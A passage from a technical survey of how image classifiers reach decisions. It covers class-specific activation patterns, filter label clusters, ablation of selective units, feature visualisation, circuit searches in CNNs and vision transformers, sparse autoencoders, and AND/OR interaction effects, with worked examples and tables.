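| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67 |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47 |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77 |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85 |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.85 |
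| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81 |

From the fourth layer on, the trees were about as accurate as the networks. From the seventh layer on, they used only nine tests, the fewest that can separate ten classes, so each digit had a single leaf. In one tree for the last layer, the first test used a unit that came on only for zeros, while other tests used units that came on for several digits.

Most of the 196 patterns in the last layer are rare. Mouton and Davel discarded every pattern that fewer than 1,000 images shared, which left 15, and the resulting tree still classified 95.75 per cent of the test images correctly. The same rule removed every pattern in the first two layers, so they could not build a tree for either one.

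In networks with narrower layers, images from different classes sometimes shared a pattern. Most cases involved oddly drawn or unusual examples. In the fifth layer of a network with 20 units per layer, four strange-looking 5s had the same pattern as 3,221 of the 3s. In a Fashion-MNIST network with 40 units per layer, one shirt shared a pattern with 2,189 pairs of trousers. Such cases show which training images the network has grouped with the wrong class at that layer. Later layers can still separate them, since all the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data.

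The tree needs only nine tests because the earlier layers have already separated the digits. It shows that a few units are enough to identify the digit, but not how those units came to separate the digits. The network doesn't necessarily rely on these nine units more than on the other 91. When most units in a layer are specific to groups of classes, many other sets of nine would probably work as well. Mouton and Davel call their trees approximations. They compared the trees' accuracy with the network's, and the two can match even when the tree and the network misclassify different images.

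### What one filter contributes

In a convolutional network, the natural unit to examine is the filter. Ido Kanter's group of physicists at Bar-Ilan University developed a way to isolate one. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, applied it to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, which they had trained on CIFAR-10. The steps are:

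1. Cut the network after a chosen layer and freeze the weights up to that point.
2. Connect that layer's outputs directly to the ten classes and train only these new connections.
3. Set all the new connections to zero except those from one filter.
4. Run the test images through the network and record the average score for each class, separately for images of each true class. This gives a table of 10 by 10 numbers.
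5. Divide the table by its largest entry and mark every entry above 0.3.

If images of cars, dogs and ships each produce high scores for all three classes, those classes form a cluster. Marked entries outside any cluster count as noise.

| Convolutional layer | Accuracy with new connections | Clusters per filter | Classes per cluster | Noise entries per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.725 | 1.36 | 2.24 | 19.6 |
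| 4 | 0.852 | 1.46 | 2.10 | 18.3 |
| 7 | 0.931 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.940 | 3.20 | 1.62 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 0.940 | 1.00 | 2.88 | 1.5 |

In the last convolutional layer, two thirds of the filters had a cluster of exactly three classes. The classes in a cluster need not look alike. For example, Tzach and colleagues show a cluster containing labels 1, 5 and 8, which are cars, dogs and ships in CIFAR-10's usual numbering.

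A single filter from this layer is useless as a classifier because it picks the same class for every image, a result Tzach and colleagues call counterintuitive. The filter's output at this point is one number, which the new connections multiply by ten fixed weights, so the class with the largest weight always scores highest. The image affects only the size of the scores, which are high for images from the filter's cluster and, on average, about a hundred times smaller for others. The filter can therefore separate the three classes in its cluster from the rest, but can't tell those three apart.

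The network adds up many such contributions to reach its final answer. Each class belongs to the clusters of about 150 of the 512 filters. An image of a car makes those 150 filters raise the score for cars, but only about 33 of their clusters also include any given other class, so the correct class wins by a wide margin on average. Accuracy stops at 94 per cent because individual images can depart far from that average. The overlap also makes individual filters dispensable. When the researchers removed about 150 of the 512 at random, accuracy stayed at about 94 per cent.

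In *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurements on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and added a more recent network, EfficientNet-B0. Clusters stayed small, averaging two of the 100 classes in the tenth layer of VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. Noise in that network fell from 988 entries per filter in the second layer to 16 in the tenth.

Meir and colleagues regard the fall in noise as the mechanism behind successful deep learning, but their data don't establish this. Noise rose again to 277 in the thirteenth layer of VGG-16, while accuracy hardly changed (0.752 and 0.745). On ImageNet, noise in EfficientNet-B0 rose from the third of its nine stages to the fourth. On CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 was more accurate than VGG-16 (0.867 against about 0.75), although its filters had about twice as much noise at the layers where each network did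 best. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that noise levels don't predict which network is better. Within one network, falling noise may simply be another sign that the classes are becoming easier to separate.

The method also has a built-in bias. The researchers train the new connections to turn filter outputs into class scores, then describe each filter through those connections, so a cluster depends on both the filter and the fitted output layer. Pruning is a more direct test. Meir and colleagues removed every connection from the tenth layer of VGG-16 that fell outside its filter's clusters, about 194,000 of 204,800, and recovered the original accuracy after a few epochs of further training. But they didn't compare this with removing as many connections at random.

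### Do class-selective units matter more?

A network may not need a particular unit to recognise a class, even if that unit responds almost exclusively to that class. Researchers test this by ablation, which means fixing the unit's output at zero and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit with a selectivity index:

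selectivity = (m1 − m2) / (m1 + m2)

Here m1 is the unit's average output for the class it responds to most strongly, and m2 is its average output for all other classes. A unit with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time from three networks: a fully connected one for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. Selective units were not more important than others. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss when it was removed was close to zero, at 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective filters tended to do less harm. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. They warned that studying networks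 through their most selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed with the measurement but objected to the use of overall accuracy. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

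Measured this way, selectivity did matter. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for its worst-affected class. Taking the largest of 365 drops always makes a unit look somewhat important, so the results need to be compared with those from removing random directions. Zhou and colleagues mixed the units of a layer through a random rotation, removed one mixture at a time and rotated back. This reduced accuracy on the worst-affected classes less than removing real units did. Removing the ten most useful units for a class cut its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units barely changed it.

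The damage from removing a single unit depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, removing single units did less damage to particular classes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the damage much further in the layer where they applied it. Both methods tend to spread information about a class over more units.

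That spreading also limits what ablation can show, because if several units do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect even if the job is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index. They trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting.

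Penalising selectivity raised the test accuracy of an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by more than 2 per cent. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 per cent when selectivity was almost zero. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to mixtures of units, and found that it had fallen in the mixtures too.

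This experiment shows that networks can classify well without class-selective units. It doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a network that has learned a bed unit may still depend on it. A unit with low selectivity can also make a clean and useful distinction. For example, a unit that comes on for exactly five of ten classes, and responds equally to all five, has an index of only about 0.38. The label clusters and the class-specific patterns can therefore exist in networks whose units score low on selectivity.

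Selective units seem more useful when they are removed in groups than when they are removed one at a time. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work by Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many units. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off 26 units specific to classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio model impaired its classification of musical genres, while switching off random units had no effect.

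The size of a unit's weights may indicate its importance better than its selectivity does. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted how much accuracy fell when the unit was removed, both overall and for the worst-affected class. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) notes that the closest earlier studies removed whole units or clusters of units, and tests whether the rule holds for individual weights. These ablations were all done on trained networks. Selective units may play a different role early in training, which *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) examines.

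### Beyond small, fully connected networks

The sharp change from image-specific to class-specific patterns is best established for small networks without refinements that are now standard. Davel and colleagues found that batch normalisation and other sources of noise in training generally raise perplexity, so a modern network may never reach one pattern per class. Smooth activation functions, which many current language models use, also have no exact off state. Davel and colleagues tested one such function, the sigmoid, counting a unit as on when its output was above 0.5. The on/off states still classified Fashion-MNIST well, though in the deeper layers they did slightly worse than the units' continuous values.

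The weight update generalises more easily, because it follows from gradient descent. With a smooth function, an example counts more or less for a unit depending on how steep the function is at that point, instead of counting fully or not at all.

Skip connections are a bigger obstacle. In the networks of Davel and colleagues, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so a layer's activations determine everything that follows. A skip connection carries information past a layer, so that layer's on/off pattern is an incomplete record of what later layers receive. Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, found that the signal on one skip connection was about eight times as large as the output of the layer it bypassed.

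They examined a compact vision transformer, a network that combines fully connected layers with attention, which exchanges information between parts of the image. Using the Kanter group's procedure on CIFAR-100, they again found small clusters, averaging 2.9 classes in the last of seven blocks. Accuracy rose from 0.46 after the first block to 0.81 after the last, but noise fell from 518 entries per unit to 300 in the sixth block and then rose to 417 in the seventh.

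Koresh and colleagues also compared pruning by cluster with random pruning, a comparison that was missing for VGG-16. When they kept only the final connections that matched each unit's clusters, removing about 94 per cent, the network reached an accuracy of about 0.77 after brief retraining. With a similar share removed at random, it reached about 0.53. The unpruned network reached 0.81. The clusters therefore identify connections that matter for the output.

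Two studies from the group extend the procedure to attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention* (2025), each head recognised between a third and a half of the 100 classes, mostly in separate clusters of one class each. *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports about 20 such clusters per head in the sixth block of a small language model, for a task with 64 labels. These results cover more kinds of network, but they all come from one group using one procedure.

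Language models that predict the next token have far more classes than any of these tasks. Meir and colleagues reason that each class must appear in at least one filter's clusters, so the 1,280 filters in the last stage of EfficientNet-B0 would seem too few for 100,000 classes. They don't rule out that 1,280 filters could be enough, because the number of classes in a filter's clusters grew from 3.6 to 15.4 between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To cover 100,000 classes even once, the filters would need an average of about 78 classes each.

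## Which recognisable features does a network combine to reach a class?

The label clusters in the previous section show which classes a filter supports, but not what in a picture activates it. A filter that raises the scores for cars and buses might respond to wheels, painted metal or the road underneath. Researchers who study features try to identify what each filter responds to, then trace the weights between features to see how the network combines them to reach a class.

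### Making a picture that turns a unit on

Collecting the images that activate a unit most strongly isn't always enough to find out what it detects. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give an example from InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The images that most strongly activate its unit 4b:409 (number 409 in layer 4b) show dogs' heads. The unit might detect heads, snouts, or a texture of fur found only on heads. We can't tell from the photographs which it is, because the head, snout and fur always appear together.

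Feature visualisation creates an image that raises a unit's output, rather than searching for an existing one. It starts with random noise and computes how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the output, and repeats. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. For the unit h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) in the small network from the first section, the procedure increases x1 and decreases x2. If the inputs must lie between 0 and 1, it ends at (1, 0). For unit 4b:409, it produces a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which supports the interpretation that the unit responds to dog heads.

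Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, treat a picture generated to maximise a unit's response as causal evidence, because everything in it is there because it made the unit respond more. But the picture shows only what activates the unit most strongly, and may leave out something unrelated that activates it more weakly, so they also check real images for a second kind of trigger.

The researchers tested one family of units in layer 3b much more thoroughly. These units seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They responded to artificial curves at the expected angle and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. When the researchers rotated an image, one unit's response gradually faded and the unit for the next angle became active. The weights were also consistent with this. Detectors of shorter curves in earlier layers excite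 a unit wherever they line up along its curve, and those facing the opposite way inhibit it.

The hardest test was to build the curve detectors from scratch. According to Olah, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, using only the researchers' account of how curve detection works. The hand-made units behaved much like the trained ones, which would be unlikely if the account were badly wrong. Olah and colleagues still can't rule out that the detectors also respond to something else in rare cases, and they don't know what many of the smaller weights do.

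### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Few units get that much attention. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced an automatic alternative that gives every convolutional unit a score for every concept in a fixed list. The list comes from Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to particular colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The method works as follows:

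1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of those positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, and mark the pixels where the unit is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the pixels that are either. This ratio is the intersection over union.
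5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest ratio.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 3,000, and the two areas share 400. The ratio of the shared area to the combined area is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives 0.04 as the cut-off for calling a unit a detector, so this unit counts as a wheel detector even though 60 per cent of what it marks isn't wheel. With the same two areas, 154 shared pixels would be enough to reach the cut-off.

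Because the procedure is fixed, researchers can compare networks by counting how many different concepts a layer's units match. It also prevents them from choosing only the units that look good. But *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit detecting something missing from Broden scores poorly, even if its meaning is clear.

One way to enlarge the vocabulary is to combine labels. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search over logical combinations of concepts, which could yield a label such as "wheel or headlight, but not bicycle". Because the search also includes single concepts, allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more formulas to choose from.

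Overlap also doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection and adds that human concept regions and unit activations match only to about 30 per cent. The paper recommends ablation, the test that Zhou and colleagues applied to their bed unit.

### How InceptionV1 assembles a car

Once the features on both sides of a connection have been identified, the weight between them can be read as part of a rule. Olah and colleagues do this for a car-detecting unit in layer 4c, which receives input from features in layer 4b for car windows, car bodies and wheels. Because the connection is convolutional, each feature has a separate weight for each position in the small area from which the unit receives input. Detecting a feature at a given position raises the unit's output if the weight there is positive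 and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Windows have positive weights at the top of the area and negative ones at the bottom, while wheels have the reverse. The car body has positive weights, which are strongest towards the bottom.

Simplifying the real weights to 1 and −1, with the body counting for 1 in any position, shows the effect of the signs. An upright car scores 1 each for its windows, wheels and body, a total of 3. In an upside-down car, the windows and wheels count −1 each and the body still counts 1, so the total is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The unit therefore responds to car parts only when they are in roughly the right places.

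The rule is an approximation. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate layer that compresses the features, and Olah and colleagues multiply the weights into that layer by the weights out of it, which ignores the ReLU in between.

Olah and colleagues also traced a longer circuit, through four layers, that recognises dogs' heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. This surprised them, because the network could have ignored direction and just looked for fur, eyes and a snout close together. They add that some of these parts also influence the later head detectors without going through either pathway. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right, as the account predicts.

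These examples are hand-picked, so they may not be typical. Olah estimates that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. Most of the units they did not understand well are therefore in later layers, closer to the choice of a class. He also says that nobody understands any non-trivial network completely. Olah and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that claims about a small circuit can be proved wrong, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They hope that claims about a whole network can eventually be broken down into claims about circuits, but they present this as speculation.

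### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to several different features, so no single name describes them. Olah and colleagues call these units polysemantic. For example, unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, which rules out a subtle property common to all three. If a unit that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of features.

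InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, with no separate unit for cars. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixing can't be due to a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe it lets a network store more features than it has units.

Suppose a layer has two units, u1 and u2. A long-eared dog produces the values (1, 0), a short-eared dog (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). Each unit responds to cars and to one kind of dog, but the next layer can still separate all three. A unit computing ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1) is active only for the car, and one computing ReLU(u1 − u2) is active only for the long-eared dog. This fails when both dogs are in the same picture, because together they produce (1, 1), the pattern for a car. Superposition therefore causes few errors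 when the features rarely occur together.

A layer with n units can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original features from such a mixture. It is a small additional network that researchers train on the recorded activations of one layer, leaving the original network unchanged. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

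f = ReLU(E·a + c)

a′ = D·f + d

and training adjusts E, c, D and d to reduce

|a − a′|² + λ·Σ f

The list f is usually much longer than a. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, while the second penalises the sum of the entries in f, so that few are active at once. Each column of D is the direction in the layer that corresponds to one entry of f.

In the example, the autoencoder could learn three columns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It can rebuild the car's pattern from the first two, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or from the third alone, with a penalty of 1. The third column gives the lower penalty, so the car gets its own entry. (In practice the columns usually have equal lengths, which raises the penalty for using the third to 1.41 but doesn't change the outcome.) The autoencoder can't distinguish a car from two dogs, because both give it the same activations.

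Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding, and report that by mid-2024 researchers were using it to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Their survey also lists its failures. Some entries never activate, and others duplicate each other. A feature may split into several narrower ones, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one. The entries can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different seed. An entry is therefore only a candidate feature, and researchers still have to work out what it responds to and test whether the network uses it.

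### Testing which connections matter

Naming features one by one is slow, so several groups now search for circuits automatically. The simplest approach is to rank connections by size. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) first look for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the network's class and its internal activations. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss dog breed, about 5 per cent of the pixels were enough, and the probability of the class rose from 0.26 to 0.53. They then run this fragment through the network, keep the most active filters in each layer, and score each connection by multiplying the size of its weights by the activity of the filter it comes from.

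Such a score finds connections that carry strong signals, but it uses absolute weights, so it doesn't distinguish connections that support a detection from those that oppose it. In the car detector, a wheel at the top could score as high as a wheel at the bottom. Suhail and colleagues supplement this score with gradients, but drawing the resulting graph for a dog photograph doesn't test whether the rest of the network can be removed.

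Activation patching provides that test. It replaces some of the network's internal values with values from a second input, whereas ablation sets them to zero, which may give later layers a combination of values that no real input would produce. Researchers run the network on a clean input, which contains the property of interest, and on a corrupted one, which lacks it. They then mix the two runs, connection by connection, to find which clean values are needed to keep the original answer.

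We can test this on the small network from the first section, whose score is s = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.5. The clean input is (1, 0.25), an A, and the corrupted input is (0.5, 1), a B. If we keep the clean h1 of 0.75 and take h2 = 0.5 from the corrupted run, the score is 0.75 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.25, so the class is still A. If we keep the clean h2 of 0.25 and take h1 = 0 from the corrupted run, the score is 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which isn't positive, so the class is B. For this pair, only the connection from h1 is enough by itself to preserve the answer.

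If the corrupted input is (1, 0.6) instead, h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0.6, and the class is still B. Keeping only the clean h1 gives 0.05, and keeping only the clean h2 gives 0.4, so either connection alone is enough to preserve the answer. A search that removes connections one at a time will remove whichever it tries first and keep the other. Two searches that try them in different orders can therefore return circuits with no connection in common.

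### Circuits in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, apply this kind of search to two vision transformers. The first, ViT-B, is an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet. The second is from OpenCLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text and classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. The circuit's components are attention heads and the fully connected blocks between them. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so researchers can replace what one component sends to another without changing anything else. This also helps with polysemantic components, because a search can keep one of a component's connections and drop the rest.

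The corrupted input is a version of the photograph in which software has cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. The search, called Vi-CD, goes through the connections one by one. It leaves a connection out of the circuit if replacing the connection's clean value with the corrupted one changes the target class's logit by less than a threshold. Each search uses 128 pictures of one class, all of which the full network classifies correctly.

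On ViT-B, the circuits kept fewer than 10 per cent of the connections and still recognised their class almost perfectly. They were about a tenth the size of equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Circuits for related classes also overlapped. Those for two corgi breeds shared many connections, and the circuit for revolvers was closest to those for rifles.

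Accuracy on pictures of one class is a limited test, because a circuit that always gave the same answer would pass it. Żukowska and colleagues therefore merged pairs of class circuits. The merged circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training, which a circuit with only one answer could not do.

They also used circuits to change what OpenCLIP does. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word such as "orange" to a picture, and the model classifies the picture by the word instead of the object. The researchers searched for the circuits that carry the effect of 13 such words. For each component in a circuit, they computed the average difference between its activations with and without the text. At run time they subtracted the part of the activation that pointed in this direction, a method called steering. The table shows the results, in per cent, for three ways of placing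 the text.

| Text placement | Attack succeeds, before and after | Accuracy on attacked pictures, before and after | Accuracy on clean pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Text around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength that cuts successful attacks by about 90 per cent, so the loss of accuracy at that strength is more informative than the size of the cut. Accuracy falls by just over one percentage point for text on the picture itself and by seven points for text around the border. Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit reduced attacks only when it also badly damaged accuracy, so the search had found connections that matter for this behaviour.

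In a second experiment, the effect was less specific to the chosen circuits. The model had to find the right caption for a harmless picture when some captions contained added words for weapons and other dangers. Steering with circuits for rifles, assault rifles and revolvers reduced how often the model retrieved a manipulated caption from 11.7 per cent to about 5 per cent, with almost no loss in ordinary retrieval. But steering random connections also reduced it to about 9 per cent, so roughly 40 per cent of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

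### Circuits that change with the images

A circuit that describes how a network recognises a zebra shouldn't depend on which zebra pictures the search uses. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class with different sets of 128 pictures. They divided the number of connections that two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either, and got values between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 would score 0.67. About a third of the connections (34.5 per cent) appeared in at least 18 of the 20 runs for their class. Connections from attention heads were the least stable.

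Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as real redundancy, meaning that the network has several overlapping ways to recognise a class and each search finds one of them. They suggest thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits rather than a single correct one. The small network shows that such redundancy can occur, but it probably doesn't explain all the variation. Circuits agreed more when the search used more pictures, as expected if part of the variation were sampling noise. Żukowska and colleagues also mention that small differences early in a search can grow as it proceeds.

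Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, see the variation as a fault to remove. They cite earlier work on language models in which paraphrasing the prompts was enough to change the circuit. Their method can be used with any search algorithm. For images, it works like this:

1. Delete each picture from the set with a probability of 0.6, and run the search on those that remain.
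2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a component if more than 95 per cent of the runs include it, with an allowance for sampling error. Certify it as outside the circuit if more than 95 per cent exclude it.
4. Make no decision about the other components, and leave them out.

Because the decisions survive so many deletions, it is possible to prove that they would also survive small changes to the original set. With deletion probability p and threshold t, the number of changes covered is

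r = log(1.5 − t) / log(p), rounded down.

For p = 0.6 and t = 0.95 this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one picture, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Covering five changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 89 per cent of the pictures in every run, and a small set would then have too few left for a useful search. With larger sets, Anani and colleagues extended the guarantee to as many as 59 changes.

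They tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes with ResNet-101, a convolutional network with skip connections. The components were the network's filters, and the uncertified search kept those with the highest relevance scores in each layer. The table gives the circuits' average accuracy on pictures of their own class, with the share of filters kept in brackets. Each circuit is shown at the size where it did best.

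| Test pictures | Whole network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C, artificially degraded pictures | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| OOD-CV, objects in unusual conditions | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers often get wrong | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

The certified circuits are smaller, and they usually changed less when Anani and colleagues repeated the search on these other datasets. For digital watches, the certified filters responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided filters, which certification leaves out, responded to hands and wrists. The researchers conclude that the unstable components were harmful as well as unnecessary, and that the certified circuit captures the concept better.

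However, these circuits are too accurate to be good descriptions of the network. On ImageNet-A, the whole network recognises 7 per cent of the pictures and the circuit recognises 94 per cent, so on most of them the circuit behaves differently from the network. Part of the gain may come from the scoring. Removing filters that support other classes makes the circuit's own class more likely to win, whatever is in the picture, and the test includes no pictures of other classes that would reveal false alarms. A stable circuit isn't necessarily faithful either, since a search that always returned the same filters would produce circuits certified as perfectly stable.

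If ResNet-101 uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful account of its decision has to include them, even though a good definition of a watch would not. Vi-CD can miss such context because its corrupted pictures keep the original background. Connections that carry only background information therefore look the same in both runs and drop out. Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object. But if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the search would tend to miss the snow.

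Even a complete list of connections would leave much of the computation unexplained. Vi-CD treats each fully connected block in ViT-B as one component, although a single block contains about 3,000 hidden units. Its circuits show which components are connected, but not which features pass between them. Żukowska and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of analysis to future work. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems. They warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence, and say it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

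## Which combinations of input parts does the output depend on?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University hides parts of the input and records how the output changes, whereas a circuit search removes connections inside the network. An internal decision here is a combination of input parts that changes the output either only when all of them are present or when at least one of them is.

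### The effect of a set of parts

The method first divides one input into n parts, such as patches of a picture or words of a sentence. To mask a part, researchers replace it with a baseline, a value meant to carry no information, such as the average over the dataset. They run the network on all 2^n combinations of visible and masked parts and record one number, v, for each. For classifiers, v is usually the log odds of the correct class, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class.

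The AND effect of a set S of parts is

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts. Suppose a picture of a car has two parts, a wheel and a window:

| Visible parts | Output v | AND effect of this set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| wheel | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| window | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
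| wheel and window | 4 | 4 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 |

The three effects add up to 4, the output for the whole picture. The joint effect of 2.5 is that output minus what each part contributes alone. For a larger set of parts, the formula subtracts the effects of all smaller sets inside it. A joint effect can be negative, like the interaction of −3 in the small network from the first section.

The formula comes from game theory, as do the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. Shapley values divide each joint effect equally among the parts involved, so the wheel gets 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 and the window gets 1.75. These also add up to 4, but they don't show that most of the score depends on both parts being present.

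### Adding OR effects

Sometimes any one of several parts is enough to produce the output. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review that calls a film "disappointing and uninspiring", where either word makes the review negative. Suppose the score for "negative" is 0 when both words are masked and 2 when at least one is visible. The AND effects are then 2 for each word and −2 for the pair. A single OR effect of 2, which counts whenever at least one word is visible, gives the same scores. With ten such words, it would take 1,023 AND effects to match the scores, but still only one OR effect.

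The OR effect of a set is

I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v_or(all parts except T)

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that this is an AND effect with the visible and masked states swapped.

To use both kinds, the method divides the output for every combination T of visible parts into two shares:

v_and(T) = 0.5·v(T) + γ(T)

v_or(T) = 0.5·v(T) − γ(T)

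The shares add up to v(T) for any value of γ(T). The method chooses the 2^n values of γ that minimise the sum of the absolute values of all effects, which favours formulas with few effects. For the film review, it assigns the whole output to the OR share, because a single effect of 2 gives a sum of 2, while effects of 2, 2 and −2 give a sum of 6.

This criterion doesn't always give a unique answer. The outputs for the car also fit an effect of 0.5 for the wheel, an OR effect of 0.5 for the pair and an AND effect of 3 for the pair. The formula in the table also has three effects with a total size of 4, but its AND effect for the pair is 2.5. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) cites a proof that only one formula made up solely of AND effects matches the outputs exactly. Once OR effects are allowed, more than one formula can match.

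### Why a few effects can be enough

The effects that a masked input triggers always add up to the network's output for that input. This follows from algebra and would hold for any list of 2^n numbers, even random ones. The informative claim is that the effects are sparse, meaning a few are large and the rest are close to zero.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that AND effects are sparse under three conditions:

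1. No effect involves more than M parts, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average output over all ways of leaving m parts visible doesn't fall as m grows.
3. This average doesn't drop too steeply when parts disappear. Measured from the fully masked output, the average with m′ visible parts is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m.

For p = 1.5, halving the number of visible parts must leave at least 35 per cent of the average output. Under these conditions, the number of effects larger than a threshold τ, among sets of one size, grows at most like

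n^(p + δ) / (τ · |η|)

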